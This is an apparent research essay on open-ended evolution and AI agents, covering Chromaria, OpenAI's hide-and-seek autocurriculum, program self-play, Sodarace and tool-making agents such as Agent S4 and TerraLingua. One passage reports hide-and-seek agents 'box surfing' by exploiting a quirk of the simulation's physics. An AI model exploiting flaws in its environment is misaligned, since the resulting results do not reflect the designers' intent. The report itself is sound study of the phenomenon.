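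To test the second condition, Soros and Stanley built a simulated world called Chromaria. Each coloured creature starts at the centre and looks for a place to plant itself where the colours under its sensors roughly match its own. If it finds one, its body stays there for the rest of the run; otherwise it disappears. At first only the coloured borders offer suitable places, but each planted body adds colours that later creatures can match. Every creature that plants itself eventually gets a turn to reproduce, so there is no competition.

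In the control runs, the creatures could not sense one another, so planted bodies created no new opportunities. Soros and Stanley ran five simulations of each kind in two differently coloured worlds, for 50,000 reproductions each. The population spread into new areas and new colours in every ordinary run, but it never grew beyond the initial state in the control runs. The creatures' positions varied about three times as much in the ordinary runs as in the control runs in one world, and two and a half times as much in the other.

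This is good evidence that the second condition matters in Chromaria, but the measure of variety is crude. Creatures that can plant themselves on one another have more places to go, so they will spread out even if they become no more sophisticated. A run of 50,000 reproductions also cannot show whether the novelty would have lasted.

Tools could meet most of the conditions. Programs can grow to any length, which meets the fourth, and a library can meet the first by admitting only tools that pass a test. The second is harder to meet because the test has to allow for new kinds of success. A library that scored every tool on the same fixed tasks, none of which involved a door, would reject the first key. The third condition applies to the agents that make and use the tools. An agent that only carries out errands has little chance to look for new problems, such as a locked door.

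The four conditions include neither resources nor rivals. Creatures in Chromaria use up no resources when they reproduce, and their population still diversified without competition. This suggests that competition is not essential, but the evidence is weak because nobody knows how far the diversification would have gone. The question remains open, and Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024), in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, report that researchers agree far more about how to recognise open-ended evolution than about what it requires.

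### Rivals as a source of new problems

If agents need an endless supply of new challenges, something has to provide them, and designing environments by hand takes researchers a great deal of work. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) calls this "the problem problem". It gives the example of a one-player version of the board game Go, in which the player tries to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent who places white stones makes it a game that has occupied millions of people for millennia.

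An autocurriculum is a series of new challenges that agents create for one another by adapting to each other. When one player changes strategy, the other has to learn a new best reply, which then makes the first player's strategy less effective. Neither player needs curiosity to try new things, because each is pursuing reward and its old strategies have stopped earning it. Leibo and colleagues believe that life solved the "problem problem" this way. The same process can also work through cooperation, when a group has to find ways to stop its members from exploiting one another.

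Rivalry can also fail to teach agents anything new. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, where each strategy loses to another, players may cycle through the same strategies forever. The usual remedy is to make agents play against many past opponents as well as the latest one, so that they do not forget how to beat the earlier ones.

Leibo and colleagues also ask why other apes, which compete too, did not accumulate inventions. They suggest that humans have an exceptionally long cultural memory, which lets them keep old solutions and build on them instead of repeating the cycle. This brings their position closer to that of Lehman and colleagues, since even if rivals supply the problems, solutions accumulate only if they are kept after the contest that produced them.

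### Tool use in hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, reported in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), became the best-known demonstration of an autocurriculum. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated arena with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly arranged walls. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. A game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers could not move during the first 96. At each step after that, the hiders scored a point if all of them were out of sight and lost a point if any was visible. The seekers scored the opposite, and neither team received points for touching objects.

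The agents went through six phases. Baker and colleagues give the number of games for each of the first five, and Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* gives the number for the last.

| Phase | What the agents learned | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase, and hiders run away | from the start |
| 2 | Hiders build forts from boxes and walls, and lock the boxes | about 25 million |
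| 3 | Seekers push ramps up to the forts and jump in | about 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | about 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the fort | about 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | about 458 million |

The researchers had expected the fourth phase to be the last. Box surfing surprised them because it exploits a quirk of the simulation. An agent can push itself along even when its feet are off the ground, and a box it is holding moves with it.

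Baker and colleagues counted it as tool use when agents moved or locked boxes and ramps to suit their purposes. They tracked the phases by measuring how far these objects moved and how many the agents locked. Calling this behavior tool use is reasonable, but the agents made no new kind of tool. They found uses for objects that the researchers had supplied, by trial and error over hundreds of millions of games, which is closer to tool discovery than to innovation. Danny Lange, a computer scientist at Unity Technologies, wondered in Quanta Magazine whether such agents might one day invent tools of their own, such as a ladder.

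The agents did not pass tools on either. Every game began with a new arena, so no fort lasted beyond the game in which the hiders built it. Only the training of the neural network that controlled the agents carried over from game to game.

A comparison by Baker and colleagues supports the idea that rivals matter. They trained other agents without opponents, rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar states. These agents moved the boxes a lot when the reward was based only on the boxes' locations, but much less when it was based on everything the agents could observe. Researchers had to specify which kinds of novelty were interesting, whereas the hiders and seekers learned this by competing with each other.

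But rivals were not enough to produce all six phases in a plain arena. With random walls, all six appeared even when the researchers fixed the size of the teams and the number and shape of the boxes. When they removed the walls as well, only two appeared. The agents had the same reason to win, but fewer ways to do it.

Baker and colleagues accept that the possible strategies in their arena are limited and that agents would probably not get beyond the six phases. This fits the objection by Lehman and colleagues that such runs "slow down and eventually end". No seventh strategy appeared, although the hiders still needed a better defence. Their score kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock them all.

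### Later contests between programs

Since 2019, researchers have repeated such contests with language models that write the competitors as programs, which allows much larger leaps between strategies. In ordinary self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself. It often settles on a strategy that small changes cannot improve, and an agent that loses no matter what it does learns nothing. Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, had a language model write programs for Car Tag, a game in which a pursuer tries to catch an evader. The programs used methods as different as tree search and learning from experience, and the best outperformed strong human-designed strategies.

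Their most successful method kept an archive of programs for each side. The language model saw a sample of earlier programs and their results, then tried to write something interestingly different. A novel program entered the archive, while one that resembled an existing program replaced it only if it was better. Rivals supplied the challenge and the archive preserved a variety of answers, much as Leibo and colleagues would recommend.

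Evolving programs to beat every earlier rival can make them more general but less varied. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs fight over a computer's memory. In each round, the model evolved a new program to beat all the champions of earlier rounds. When it evolved programs against just one opponent, they collectively beat or matched 283 of 294 programs written by people, but any single one beat only about 28 per cent of them. Over many rounds of the full contest, the new programs did better against human-written opponents they had not trained against. But programs from separate runs also behaved more and more alike, which Kumar and colleagues interpret as convergence on one general-purpose strategy.

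Kumar and colleagues kept the old champions in the contest to avoid repetition, but this also weakens the demand for anything new and gradually turns the contest into a fixed problem. The latest champion is one of two opponents in round 2 but one of twenty by round 20, so beating it matters less to the overall result. The researchers point out that the task therefore changes less with each round.

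The same levelling off appears across a wider range of systems. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys work in which agents adapt to one another or to an environment that changes with them. Performance improved in most settings, but the gains shrank as the systems approached a plateau, even when the systems generated new tasks or worlds as the agents improved. However, this evidence concerns performance, and a score with a maximum has to level off even if agents keep finding new ways to reach it. Zong and colleagues hope that systems will get past the plateau by revising the rules of their own evolution, but they found little work that attempts this.

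### Two halves of one loop

The two views are compatible on the main point. Lehman and colleagues explain how inventions can create new needs, and Winters and Charbonneau explain why those needs matter, since a society that meets them gains the resources to invent again. Together, these effects form a loop. Rivals are another source of needs. In hide-and-seek, where rivals were the main source, each team kept creating new problems for the other, but the agents could add nothing lasting to the arena, and they stopped finding new solutions.

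The disagreement is over whether the loop keeps itself going. Lehman and colleagues expect it to, but their theory includes no costs. In bitw0r1d, most societies collapse because technology that meets no need is costly to keep. Without the cost term, R would be C_S·E, which reaches zero only if the two strings have nothing in common, so few societies would go bankrupt.

Digital tools may be closer to this case, where tools take few resources to keep. Storing an unused program takes almost none, though an agent still has to spend time searching a crowded library and testing what it finds. If storage, searching and testing continue to take little, the collapses in bitw0r1d are a poor guide to what agents will do. The danger of collapse would be gone, but new needs would still be necessary because R still could not exceed C_S.

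An experiment could test the two views by giving agents plenty of resources and no rivals, and letting them leave lasting inventions. If Lehman and colleagues are right, those inventions alone should keep the agents inventing. If the agents stop, and start again only when the researchers add rivals or new problems, lasting inventions are not enough. *TerraLingua* made part of this comparison by running its agents under both scarcity and abundance.

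## Whether agents can invent better interfaces than people give them

Both views assume that agents can invent useful things. Lasting inventions and growing needs will not keep a process going if its agents can only use what people gave them. In 2022 Lehman and colleagues tested whether a language model could learn to invent in a domain missing from its training data. Researchers have since turned to a more practical version of the question, whether agents can design better interfaces for themselves than people do.

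### Walking robots in Sodarace

Sodarace is a simulated two-dimensional world in which the goal is to build robots that travel as far as possible. A robot consists of point masses joined by springs, and it moves because some of the springs lengthen and shorten rhythmically. Lehman and colleagues wanted a language model that could write a Python program for a robot suited to a given terrain. No model had seen programs of this kind, so the first of the experiment's three stages was to produce examples.

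In the first stage, an evolutionary search produced the examples on flat ground. The researchers divided height, width and mass into 12 ranges each, giving 1,728 niches that could each hold one robot. Each run began with a simple robot that a person had written. At each step, the search picked a robot at random from the occupied niches, and a small language model changed its program much as a human programmer might. The search kept the new robot only if its niche was empty or it travelled farther than the robot already there. Each run made 1,024,000 evaluations, and nearly all the starting designs eventually led to robots in most of the niches.

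This method keeps robots that a search for the single fastest one would discard. A short, slow robot performs poorly on flat ground but may be the only kind that fits through a tunnel. One of the four starting designs still produced robots that scored well through chaotic movements, which seemed to work only on flat ground, and the researchers left these robots out of the later stages.

In the second stage, they trained language models on up to 280,000 of the evolved programs. They then drew 1,024 robots from each model and compared them with 1,024 from the training data. The two samples were about equally good and equally varied, so the models had learned to write programs for working robots, though they had learned much less about why the robots worked. When the researchers trained a model to estimate how far a robot would travel, its estimates for robots from the excluded starting design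 had a correlation of only 0.08 with the real distances.

The third stage used reinforcement learning, which rewarded each model for the distance its robot covered. Each model faced three terrains: a wall on the left, a wall on the right, and either a tunnel or bumpy ground. Lehman and colleagues chose them so that no single robot would do well on all three. Training sometimes failed, but the successful models wrote a different robot for each terrain, such as a very short one for the tunnel. These robots usually matched, and sometimes beat, the best of 1,024 robots drawn from the training data or from the second-stage model.

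The model may have succeeded by memorising one robot for each of the three terrains it was given, rather than by learning to design robots to suit the terrain. A further test, in which the researchers varied the height of the tunnel smoothly, suggests that something like this happened. Tall robots are faster but get stuck in low tunnels, so a model that had learned to suit robots to the terrain would have produced taller robots for higher tunnels. Instead, the model produced the same robot for every height, and that robot could not get through all the tunnels.

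Each robot ran alone on terrain that the researchers had designed, so the theory of detached conditional things went untested. People also designed the interface through which the programs built robots in 2022, with no input from the language model. The model's success in early trials depended on that interface. A plain list of masses and springs worked less well than a pair of commands, one for adding a mass and one for adding a spring, which looked more like the Python code in the model's training data.

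### Agents that write their own tools

In 2023 several groups had language models write tools for their own use. *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) split the work between two models. GPT-4, a strong and expensive model, wrote a Python function to solve three examples of a type of problem, tested it on three more, and packaged it with instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper model, then used the function on all later problems of that type. A third model, the dispatcher, could send each new problem to a suitable tool, or set it aside until there were enough similar problems to make a new tool.

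On six types of problem, such as finding a time for a meeting, the cheap model did about as well as GPT-4 when both used the tools. The tools were standard algorithms. For a puzzle about the order of five objects, GPT-4 wrote a function that tries every possible order and keeps the one that fits the clues. Cai and colleagues mainly added reuse, since a tool made once, at high cost, could be used on hundreds of later problems.

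Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the video game Minecraft, wrote new skills as programs and accumulated them. CREATOR, from the same year, had a model write a general tool for a problem and then apply it to the particular case. *LLM With Tools* (2024) reports that CREATOR's tools also worked in similar situations, but *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states that the system does not retain them. In 2025 Alita, a general-purpose agent with very few built-in tools, packaged the tools it made in a standard format so that it could reuse them.

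*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) moved toolmaking into the middle of a task. Its agent fixes software bugs and starts with only a shell. After every step, the agent gets a message prompting it to consider whether a new tool would help. One tool it made edits a file and gives a warning if the text to be replaced is not there. The usual shell command, sed, gives no such warning, so an agent can wrongly believe that it has changed a file. In the notation of Agashe and colleagues, the new tool improves the observations (O) as well as the requests (A).

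Xia and colleagues tested the parts of their method on 50 problems, using the model Claude 4.5 Sonnet. It solved 31 with the shell alone, 32 when its opening instructions suggested making tools, and 38 when it was also reminded about toolmaking after every step. The reminder only slightly increased the number of tools, from 2.9 to 3.3 per problem. It may have led the agent to make more suitable tools, or the agent may have benefited from stopping to think. The researchers didn't test a reminder that left out toolmaking, so they couldn't separate the two explanations. The gain was smaller on the full set of 500 problems, where the success rate rose from 70.6 to 75.4 per cent.

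A comparison with SWE-agent tests more directly whether agents can outdo human designers. SWE-agent is a program of nearly 7,000 lines, including tools for viewing and editing files, that people designed for language models. On 731 harder problems, the same Claude model solved 43.6 per cent with SWE-agent and 45.8 per cent with tools it made itself. The difference is about 16 problems, and Xia and colleagues took the SWE-agent figure from a public leaderboard instead of running it again. The comparison therefore suggests only that the agent's tools were about as good as the human ones, which is still impressive for tools made on the spot.

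Toolmaking can also hurt performance if the model is too weak for it. GPT-5-Nano, a small model, solved 22 of the 50 test problems with the shell alone but only 7 when encouraged to make tools. It did not understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop.

Live-SWE-agent discards its tools after each task, so it has to make another file editor the next time it needs one. Shen and colleagues built a system that keeps its tools. If their agent finds no suitable tool in its library, it files a request, and a separate process writes the tool, tests it and has a second model review it. Between tasks, the system merges duplicates and removes tools that are rarely useful or often fail. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes other recent agents that turn their experience into reusable tools, such as MetaAgent. In these systems, each tool is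 added because one task needed it. Agent S4 (Agashe and colleagues, October 2026) instead evolves a collection of tools and judges the collection by how well it works on many tasks.

### How Agent S4 evolves an interface

Agent S4 uses one small, openly available model, Qwen3.8-27B, in two roles. As the task agent, the model attempts tasks on a computer. As the meta-agent, it studies records of those attempts and rewrites the software that the task agent works with. The model and its harness stay the same, so any difference in results between early and late versions of the software has to come from the software or from chance.

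That software is a repository, a package of Python functions with notes on when and how to use them. The task agent's instructions include only the package's location and how to list its contents, and the agent has to explore the rest. Evolution starts from a seed repository of 15 functions for simple tasks, such as taking a screenshot, clicking a point, listing the open browser tabs and extracting the text of an Office file.

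The main run used OSWorld V2, a benchmark of 108 long tasks in desktop and web applications. It had 25 construction steps, and each step went as follows:

1. The system drew two repositories at random and made the one with the higher validation score a parent. Every third step used two parents.
2. The meta-agent received the parent's code, a notebook from earlier steps, and full records of the task agent's attempts at 30 practice tasks, with their scores. It had two hours, and a spare virtual computer on which to try out its code.
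3. In a mutation, the meta-agent added, revised or removed functions and notes in one repository. In a crossover, it combined two repositories into one, choosing between functions that did similar things.
4. The task agent attempted the 30 practice tasks with the new repository, and also 16 validation tasks.

The validation tasks came from the benchmark, and the meta-agent never saw them or the scores on them. The scores affected the run only by determining which repositories became parents. This guards against tools that fit the practice tasks too closely. A function that helps with only one practice task will not raise the validation score, so it does not make its repository more likely to be drawn as the next parent.

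Every new repository joined the population, even if its score was poor, but after steps 10 and 20 the five with the lowest scores could no longer become parents. Some independent evidence supports keeping mediocre versions. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four other methods for evolving agents and compared how much further improvement different agents led to. The agent with the highest score did not lead to the largest average improvement in any of the four groups they examined.

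Each new repository cost about $63, of which $2 went to the meta-agent's work and the rest to testing the result on 46 tasks. Finding out whether a new tool was any good therefore cost about thirty times as much as writing it, which fits Weitzman's argument that growth depends on our ability to process ideas.

### Cropping a video in Shotcut

One validation task shows what a better interface can do. The agent has to use the video editor Shotcut to cut a watermark off a promotional video and export a file smaller than 1 MiB (1,048,576 bytes).

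With the seed repository, the agent used Shotcut's graphical interface. It took until its 46th call to open the video and add a crop filter by clicking. It then typed the crop values into small number boxes, checked them and retyped them until about call 66. Much later it saved the project, quit the program and answered a prompt about saving. It ran out of steps after 87 minutes, while still in the export settings, and scored zero.

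With an evolved repository, the agent found a Shotcut module in the list of functions and read its documentation. It learned that Shotcut's rendering engine, melt, can run without the window. A Shotcut project is a file, so the agent wrote one with an instruction to crop 96 rows of pixels off the top. At calls 66 and 67 it had melt render the project. The result was 1,008,198 bytes, just under the limit. The agent checked a frame from late in the video and finished in less than half the steps of the first attempt.

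People had already written melt, so the meta-agent did not invent video rendering. It found a way to use the engine without the window and recorded the method where later attempts could find it. The task agent could run code in both attempts, so the seed version might in principle have found melt by itself, but it had no information that melt was there and no convenient way to start it.

The example is not typical of every task. It comes from a repository that the system did not select, and compares only two attempts. Agashe and colleagues also describe failures. In one task, the agent had to learn an animation from a tutorial video. It twice called a helper function with the wrong arguments before getting it to work, and still did not complete the task.

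The pattern from the Shotcut case also appeared with the selected repository on a task outside the validation set. The task was to upload documents to a mortgage website. An agent limited to the screen clicked on the same file more than thirty times without selecting it and uploaded nothing. An agent with the repository queried the browser for the page's ten upload fields, attached the files to them directly and submitted the form.

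### What evolution added to the score

In the headline result, Qwen3.8-27B completed 5.56 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld V2 with a fixed interface and 25.93 per cent with the evolved one. The agent with the fixed interface could use only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. The agent with the evolved repository could also write and run Python code directly, which is a large advantage with or without a repository. Agashe and colleagues separated the effect of running code from the effect of the repository on the 92 tasks they had not used for validation.

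| What the agent could use | Tasks in the test | Success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed screen interface | 108 | 5.56% | 6 |
| Code and the evolved repository | 108 | 25.93% | 28 |
| Code alone | 92 | 16.30% | 15 |
| Code and the seed repository | 92 | 18.48% | 17 |
| Code and the evolved repository | 92 | 23.91% | 22 |

With code alone, the agent completed 15 of the 92 tasks, already far more than with the fixed interface. Adding the seed repository raised the total to 17, and evolution raised it to 22. So most of the fivefold improvement came from letting the agent run code, which was the researchers' decision.

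Five tasks out of 92 is a useful gain, but chance could account for some of it. Agashe and colleagues report only one score for each setting. When they tested one repository six times on the 16 validation tasks, the number completed ranged from two to four. Wang and colleagues ran their agents eight times on each benchmark, and on one with 97 tasks, the standard deviation between runs of the same agent was two to four percentage points. If scores on OSWorld V2 vary as much, a difference of 5.4 points between two single runs is encouraging but not conclusive.

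Wang and colleagues also found that an agent can improve overall while getting worse at some tasks. They evolved sixteen agents and compared each with the version it started from. Average success rose in eleven cases and fell in five. But all sixteen evolved agents completed some tasks that the original had failed in all eight attempts, and failed every time at some tasks that the original had completed. Agent S4 was not among them, but its five extra tasks may also be a net figure, with more than five tasks gained and some lost.

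OSWorld V2 also gives partial scores for unfinished tasks, and these changed less. The average across the 92 tasks was 45.7 per cent with code alone, 44.6 with the seed and 47.0 with the evolved repository. The evolved interface seems to have helped the agent finish tasks it could already do most of.

The small model with its evolved repository also completed more tasks than two much larger ones, Claude Opus 4.8 (20.6 per cent) and GPT-5.5 (13.0 per cent). It cost $1.30 per task to run, against $72.40 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $25.50 for GPT-5.5. But the larger models had to work through the screen, so this comparison too is partly between interfaces. GPT-5.5 mostly worked around the screen interface, which was made for people. It used 78 per cent of its budget on code, programming interfaces and file operations, even though it had to type each program into a window and read the result from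 a screenshot.

A second run gave similar results on ScienceBoard, a benchmark of 169 tasks in six scientific applications, including GRASS GIS for maps and Lean for mathematical proofs. The agent completed 70 tasks (41.4 per cent) with a fixed interface, 93 (55.03 per cent) with the seed repository and 99 (58.58 per cent) after evolution. Evolution again contributed the smaller gain, and the total includes the 15 validation tasks that had guided selection. Agashe and colleagues did not report a score for code alone, so the 23-task gain with the seed repository could be due to code, the seed or both.

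The practice tasks for ScienceBoard had no automatic checkers, so the meta-agent had to improve the repository without being told which attempts had succeeded. The largest gain was in KAlgebra, a program for algebra and graphs, where the success rate rose from 48 to 68 per cent. In some tasks, evolution reduced the number of steps without changing the outcome. For example, the agent plotted one function correctly with either repository, but took 68 steps with the seed and 11 with the evolved version.

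### New interfaces and extensions

Agashe and colleagues counted 27 new interfaces and 261 extensions that the meta-agent created over the 25 steps on OSWorld V2. A new interface is a module that the seed did not have, such as one for the image editor GIMP, and an extension is an operation added to an existing module. The selected repository contained 8 of the new interfaces and 62 of the extensions. On ScienceBoard, the meta-agent created 7 new interfaces and 91 extensions.

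By this count, deepening outnumbers invention by about ten to one on OSWorld V2 and thirteen to one on ScienceBoard. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the way code is divided into modules is a poor measure of its originality. An extension that lets the agent build pivot tables may be a bigger advance than a new module with a single function. The 27 modules also include repeated efforts. Different repositories in the population had modules called "musescore", "mscore" and "music", and the first two both refer to MuseScore, a music notation program.

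The history of the selected repository shows when the new interfaces arrived. Only five construction steps contributed to it:

| Step | What the meta-agent did | Functions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Started from the seed | 15 |
| 1 | Added modules for web pages, LibreOffice, images and documents | 46 |
| 2 | Added modules for presentations, GIMP and PDF files | 70 |
| 3 | Combined the repositories from steps 1 and 2 | 71 |
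| 10 | Extended the modules for LibreOffice, presentations, images and the screen | 98 |
| 22 | Added a module for video, audio and music, and extended the one for GIMP | 118 |

Seven of the eight new interfaces came in the first two steps. The crossover at step 3 added only one function, which is unsurprising because one parent was a revised copy of the other. This line then produced one more new module in 22 steps. The rest of the population kept creating modules until step 23, so the meta-agent could still invent new ones, but most of the later modules did not reach the winning repository.

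The meta-agent was told that fixing or removing a helper could be as useful as adding one, but at every step leading to the winning repository it only added helpers, and the code grew from 533 lines to 6,883. The best average partial score on the validation tasks stayed between 51 and 54 per cent each time the researchers repeated the evaluation, although the number of tasks that the leading repository completed rose to four out of 16.

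In Collis and colleagues' terms, this was innovation, since the meta-agent worked out from a record of failures what kind of tool would help. But the innovation was narrow, because its modules gave the agent better access to programs that people had written, such as LibreOffice and melt, and added no new kind of program. The same repository also slightly helped a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which had not made it.

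The meta-agent could decide how to meet a need, but it could not choose which needs to meet. Agashe and colleagues mention new modules for LibreOffice, GIMP, Shotcut, REAPER, MuseScore, LabPlot and Zotero, and all seven applications appear in the 30 practice tasks. The meta-agent built tools for the software those tasks required, much as the model at Amazon did for its checks.

Other AI models wrote the practice tasks, following targets the researchers had based on the benchmark. The researchers then had a model make the tasks harder, because tasks the agent finished easily gave the meta-agent little to improve, as Winters and Charbonneau would expect. So models can supply new needs as well as tools. But in this experiment they supplied no new needs during evolution, because all 25 steps used the same 30 tasks.

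## Whether agents build on the tools that others leave behind

An agent that invents alone has to finish the whole invention before its run ends. If Live-SWE-agent left its file editor where other agents could find it, instead of discarding it, they would not have to make their own, and one of them might add a function that it lacked. These additions matter more for open-endedness than the saved work does, because a long enough series of them can lead to tools that no single agent could have made from scratch.

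### Cumulative culture

Building on the tools that others leave behind is cumulative culture, which Paige and Perreault think made stone tools more complex. Borg, Buskell and colleagues, in *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*, define culture as information that individuals pass on through social learning. According to *TerraLingua*, culture accumulates only if individuals copy one another faithfully, the population retains useful changes, and later individuals refine or recombine what they receive. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* calls this building on earlier work by its common name, the "ratchet effect".

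Programs are easy to copy and store, so they meet the first two conditions. The third is doubtful, because agents may ignore the tools they receive or use them without improving them.

Most definitions of cumulative culture also require each change to be an improvement, but Borg and colleagues count a tradition as cumulative if its changes last, even if they are useless or harmful. They also distinguish "tall" from "wide" evolution, using fishing as an example. People who catch fish by hitting them with a stick may sharpen the stick, then lengthen it, then add a stone tip, and finally make a device for throwing it. This is tall evolution, because each step needs the one before. If the same people also learn to poison the water and to trap fish in tidal pools, their culture becomes wider, but none of these methods builds on another. Borg and colleagues suspect that open-endedness needs both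 kinds, partly because separate traditions can combine.

A culture can look cumulative without being so. According to one theory, when a chimpanzee takes up a technique that others already use, the others have only drawn its attention to the right objects, and it works out the technique for itself. If so, any chimpanzee could have invented the technique alone, and the culture never gets beyond what one chimpanzee can do. The same problem arises with language models, because they have learned from much the same text. If two agents have similar file editors, the second may have written its own. Evidence of tool passing therefore has to show that an agent used another agent's tool, or made something it could not have made without that tool.

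Researchers used to regard accumulation as the special feature of human culture. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, argue that animal culture accumulates too. Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) describes some of their examples. A young leafcutter ant queen carries a mouthful of her mother's fungus to her new colony, and over millions of years this fungus has diverged genetically from the wild kind. Humpback whale songs spread between groups and grow more complex. But Morgan says that such systems run into constraints and stop developing, whereas human culture "never has to stop". He hypothesizes that people can plan long procedures with goals nested inside other goals, as in making breakfast, and that other animals may be unable to.

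Borg and colleagues leave open whether any animal culture is cumulative, but they agree that only human culture appears to be both cumulative and unbounded. So even good evidence that agents build on one another's tools would not establish strong open-endedness, because the process might still reach a limit, as it apparently has in whales.

### A world in which artifacts outlive their makers

*TerraLingua* looked for cumulative culture in a population of language-model agents. The agents live on a 50-by-50 grid whose edges wrap around. Each run begins with 20 agents, all using the same 32-billion-parameter model. An agent starts with 50 units of energy, loses one at each time step and gains more by stepping onto food. It dies when its energy reaches zero or after 100 steps. An agent with enough energy can produce a child, which inherits its personality traits with small random changes.

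An agent sees only the cells around it. At each step it chooses one action, such as moving, giving energy or taking it from a neighbour, and it can broadcast a message to agents nearby. It also writes a short memory, which it gets back at the next step.

An artifact in this world is a named piece of text of up to 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The maker decides how long it will last, which can be forever. An agent that enters the artifact's cell can read it, change it, carry it away or destroy it. Runs can last 3,000 steps, or thirty full lifetimes, so an artifact can reach agents born long after its maker died. A message reaches only the agents nearby when it is sent, and they have to repeat it for anyone else to hear it.

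Some artifacts became tools that other agents used or built on. One agent left markers on the grid to help it find its way, and other agents later used them to navigate and find food. In another lineage, agents wrote survival guides that drew on earlier guides and extended them.

The researchers ran eight versions of the world, five times each:

- CORE, the standard version, has scarce food, free artifacts and a prompt that encourages agents to choose their own goals.
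- LONG MEMORY shows agents the last 20 steps instead of one.
- NO PERSONALITY removes the personality traits.
- NO MOTIVATION removes the encouragement from the prompt.
- CREATIVE tells agents that they are driven to create and innovate.
- ARTIFACT COST charges 10 units of energy for each artifact.
- INERT lets agents make artifacts but not perceive or use any.
- ABUNDANCE provides plenty of food and also shows agents the last 20 steps.

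Afterwards, two Claude models analysed the logs. One compared each artifact with all the earlier ones in its run and scored its novelty from 0 to 5, and the researchers averaged five such scores. The other used what the maker had seen and remembered to identify the earlier artifacts that had influenced the new one. The depth of a lineage is the number of links in the longest chain of influence, counting only links that the model identified with at least 70 per cent confidence.

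### What readable artifacts changed

CORE and INERT differ only in whether agents can perceive and use artifacts, so they make the cleanest comparison. Agents in CORE made 5.31 artifacts each on average, against 3.29 in INERT. The share of highly novel artifacts was 0.21 per cent in CORE and 0.12 per cent in INERT, and the average complexity score was 0.68 against 0.60. *TerraLingua* concludes that culture accumulates only when artifacts stay readable.

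Agents that can see artifacts write more of them. This is the most solid of these results, because it involves no judgement by a language model, but agents could write more artifacts without building on what others wrote.

The novelty result is weaker. About two artifacts in a thousand were novel, against one in a thousand in INERT runs, and the length of the runs may explain some of the gap. To count as novel, an artifact has to differ from everything before it in the same run. This gets harder as artifacts accumulate, and INERT runs were long and produced a great many. The first note in one run, "Hello, I'm alive!", received the maximum novelty score of 5. Such easy points are available only near the start, so they make up a smaller share of a longer run.

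The complexity score combines four properties of an artifact's text: its size after compression, the rarity of its words, how hard it is for a small language model to predict, and how deeply its clauses are nested. None of them measures whether the artifact is useful. Agents in ARTIFACT COST could read one another's artifacts, yet they scored 0.60, the same as those in INERT. A population can also score high without accumulating artifacts for long. The highest score, 0.73, came from CREATIVE, where the agents neglected food and the population died out after 108 steps on average.

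The populations in INERT also survived longer, an average of 2,251 steps compared with 1,671 in CORE. The researchers think this is because the agents had less to process. Whatever the reason, the result counts somewhat against the idea that the artifacts were good tools, since maps to food and survival guides should have helped a population survive. There were only five runs of each kind, though, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

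Lineage depth is the most direct measure of building on earlier work. The last column of the table gives run length divided by the depth of the deepest lineage, because some populations had much more time than others.

| Version | Average length of run (steps) | Artifacts per agent | Average depth of deepest lineage | Steps per link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | 1,671 | 5.31 | 175 | 9.5 |
| NO MOTIVATION | 1,590 | 2.33 | 152 | 10.5 |
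| LONG MEMORY | 755 | 2.84 | 200 | 3.8 |
| ABUNDANCE | 419 | 3.70 | 102 | 4.1 |
| INERT | 2,251 | 3.29 | 51 | 44 |

INERT was bound to have shallow lineages, because agents cannot build on artifacts they cannot see. The depth of 51 that its chains reached is more surprising. Agents may have remembered their own earlier artifacts or heard about other agents' artifacts in messages, or the Claude model may have identified influence where there was none. These factors probably also explain part of the depth in CORE. But CORE reached a far greater depth, 175, in less time, so many of its links are likely to be real.

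*TerraLingua* also contrasts the depth of 175 in CORE with 102 in ABUNDANCE, and takes the difference as a sign that well-fed agents made novel things but seldom built on earlier ones. The table does not support this, because the ABUNDANCE runs were only a quarter as long and their deepest lineages gained links more than twice as often. ABUNDANCE also differs from CORE in both food and memory. LONG MEMORY is a better comparison because it differs from ABUNDANCE only in food, and lineages deepened at nearly the same rate in both. These rates are crude, since each is one average divided by another, and lineages may grow fastest early in a run. But they give no reason to think that plentiful food stopped agents from building on earlier work. Plentiful food seems to have shortened the lives of the populations, whose agents fought over territory more than those in other conditions.

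The paper also concludes that culture grows when agents store knowledge in the world, and not when they can see more of their own past. LONG MEMORY complicates this conclusion because it had the deepest lineages. CORE does have the advantage of producing more "hubs", artifacts that drew on many earlier ones and influenced many later ones. Hubs were rare or absent in ABUNDANCE and INERT.

On average, 40.6 per cent of the agents in a community read a given artifact from that community, compared with 6.0 per cent of the agents outside it. But the researchers identified the communities from records of who dealt with whom, and gave an exchange of artifacts ten times the weight of a message. To some extent, then, sharing artifacts is what made agents members of the same community. Agents also have to be in the same place as an artifact to read it, so neighbours would share more artifacts in any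 case.

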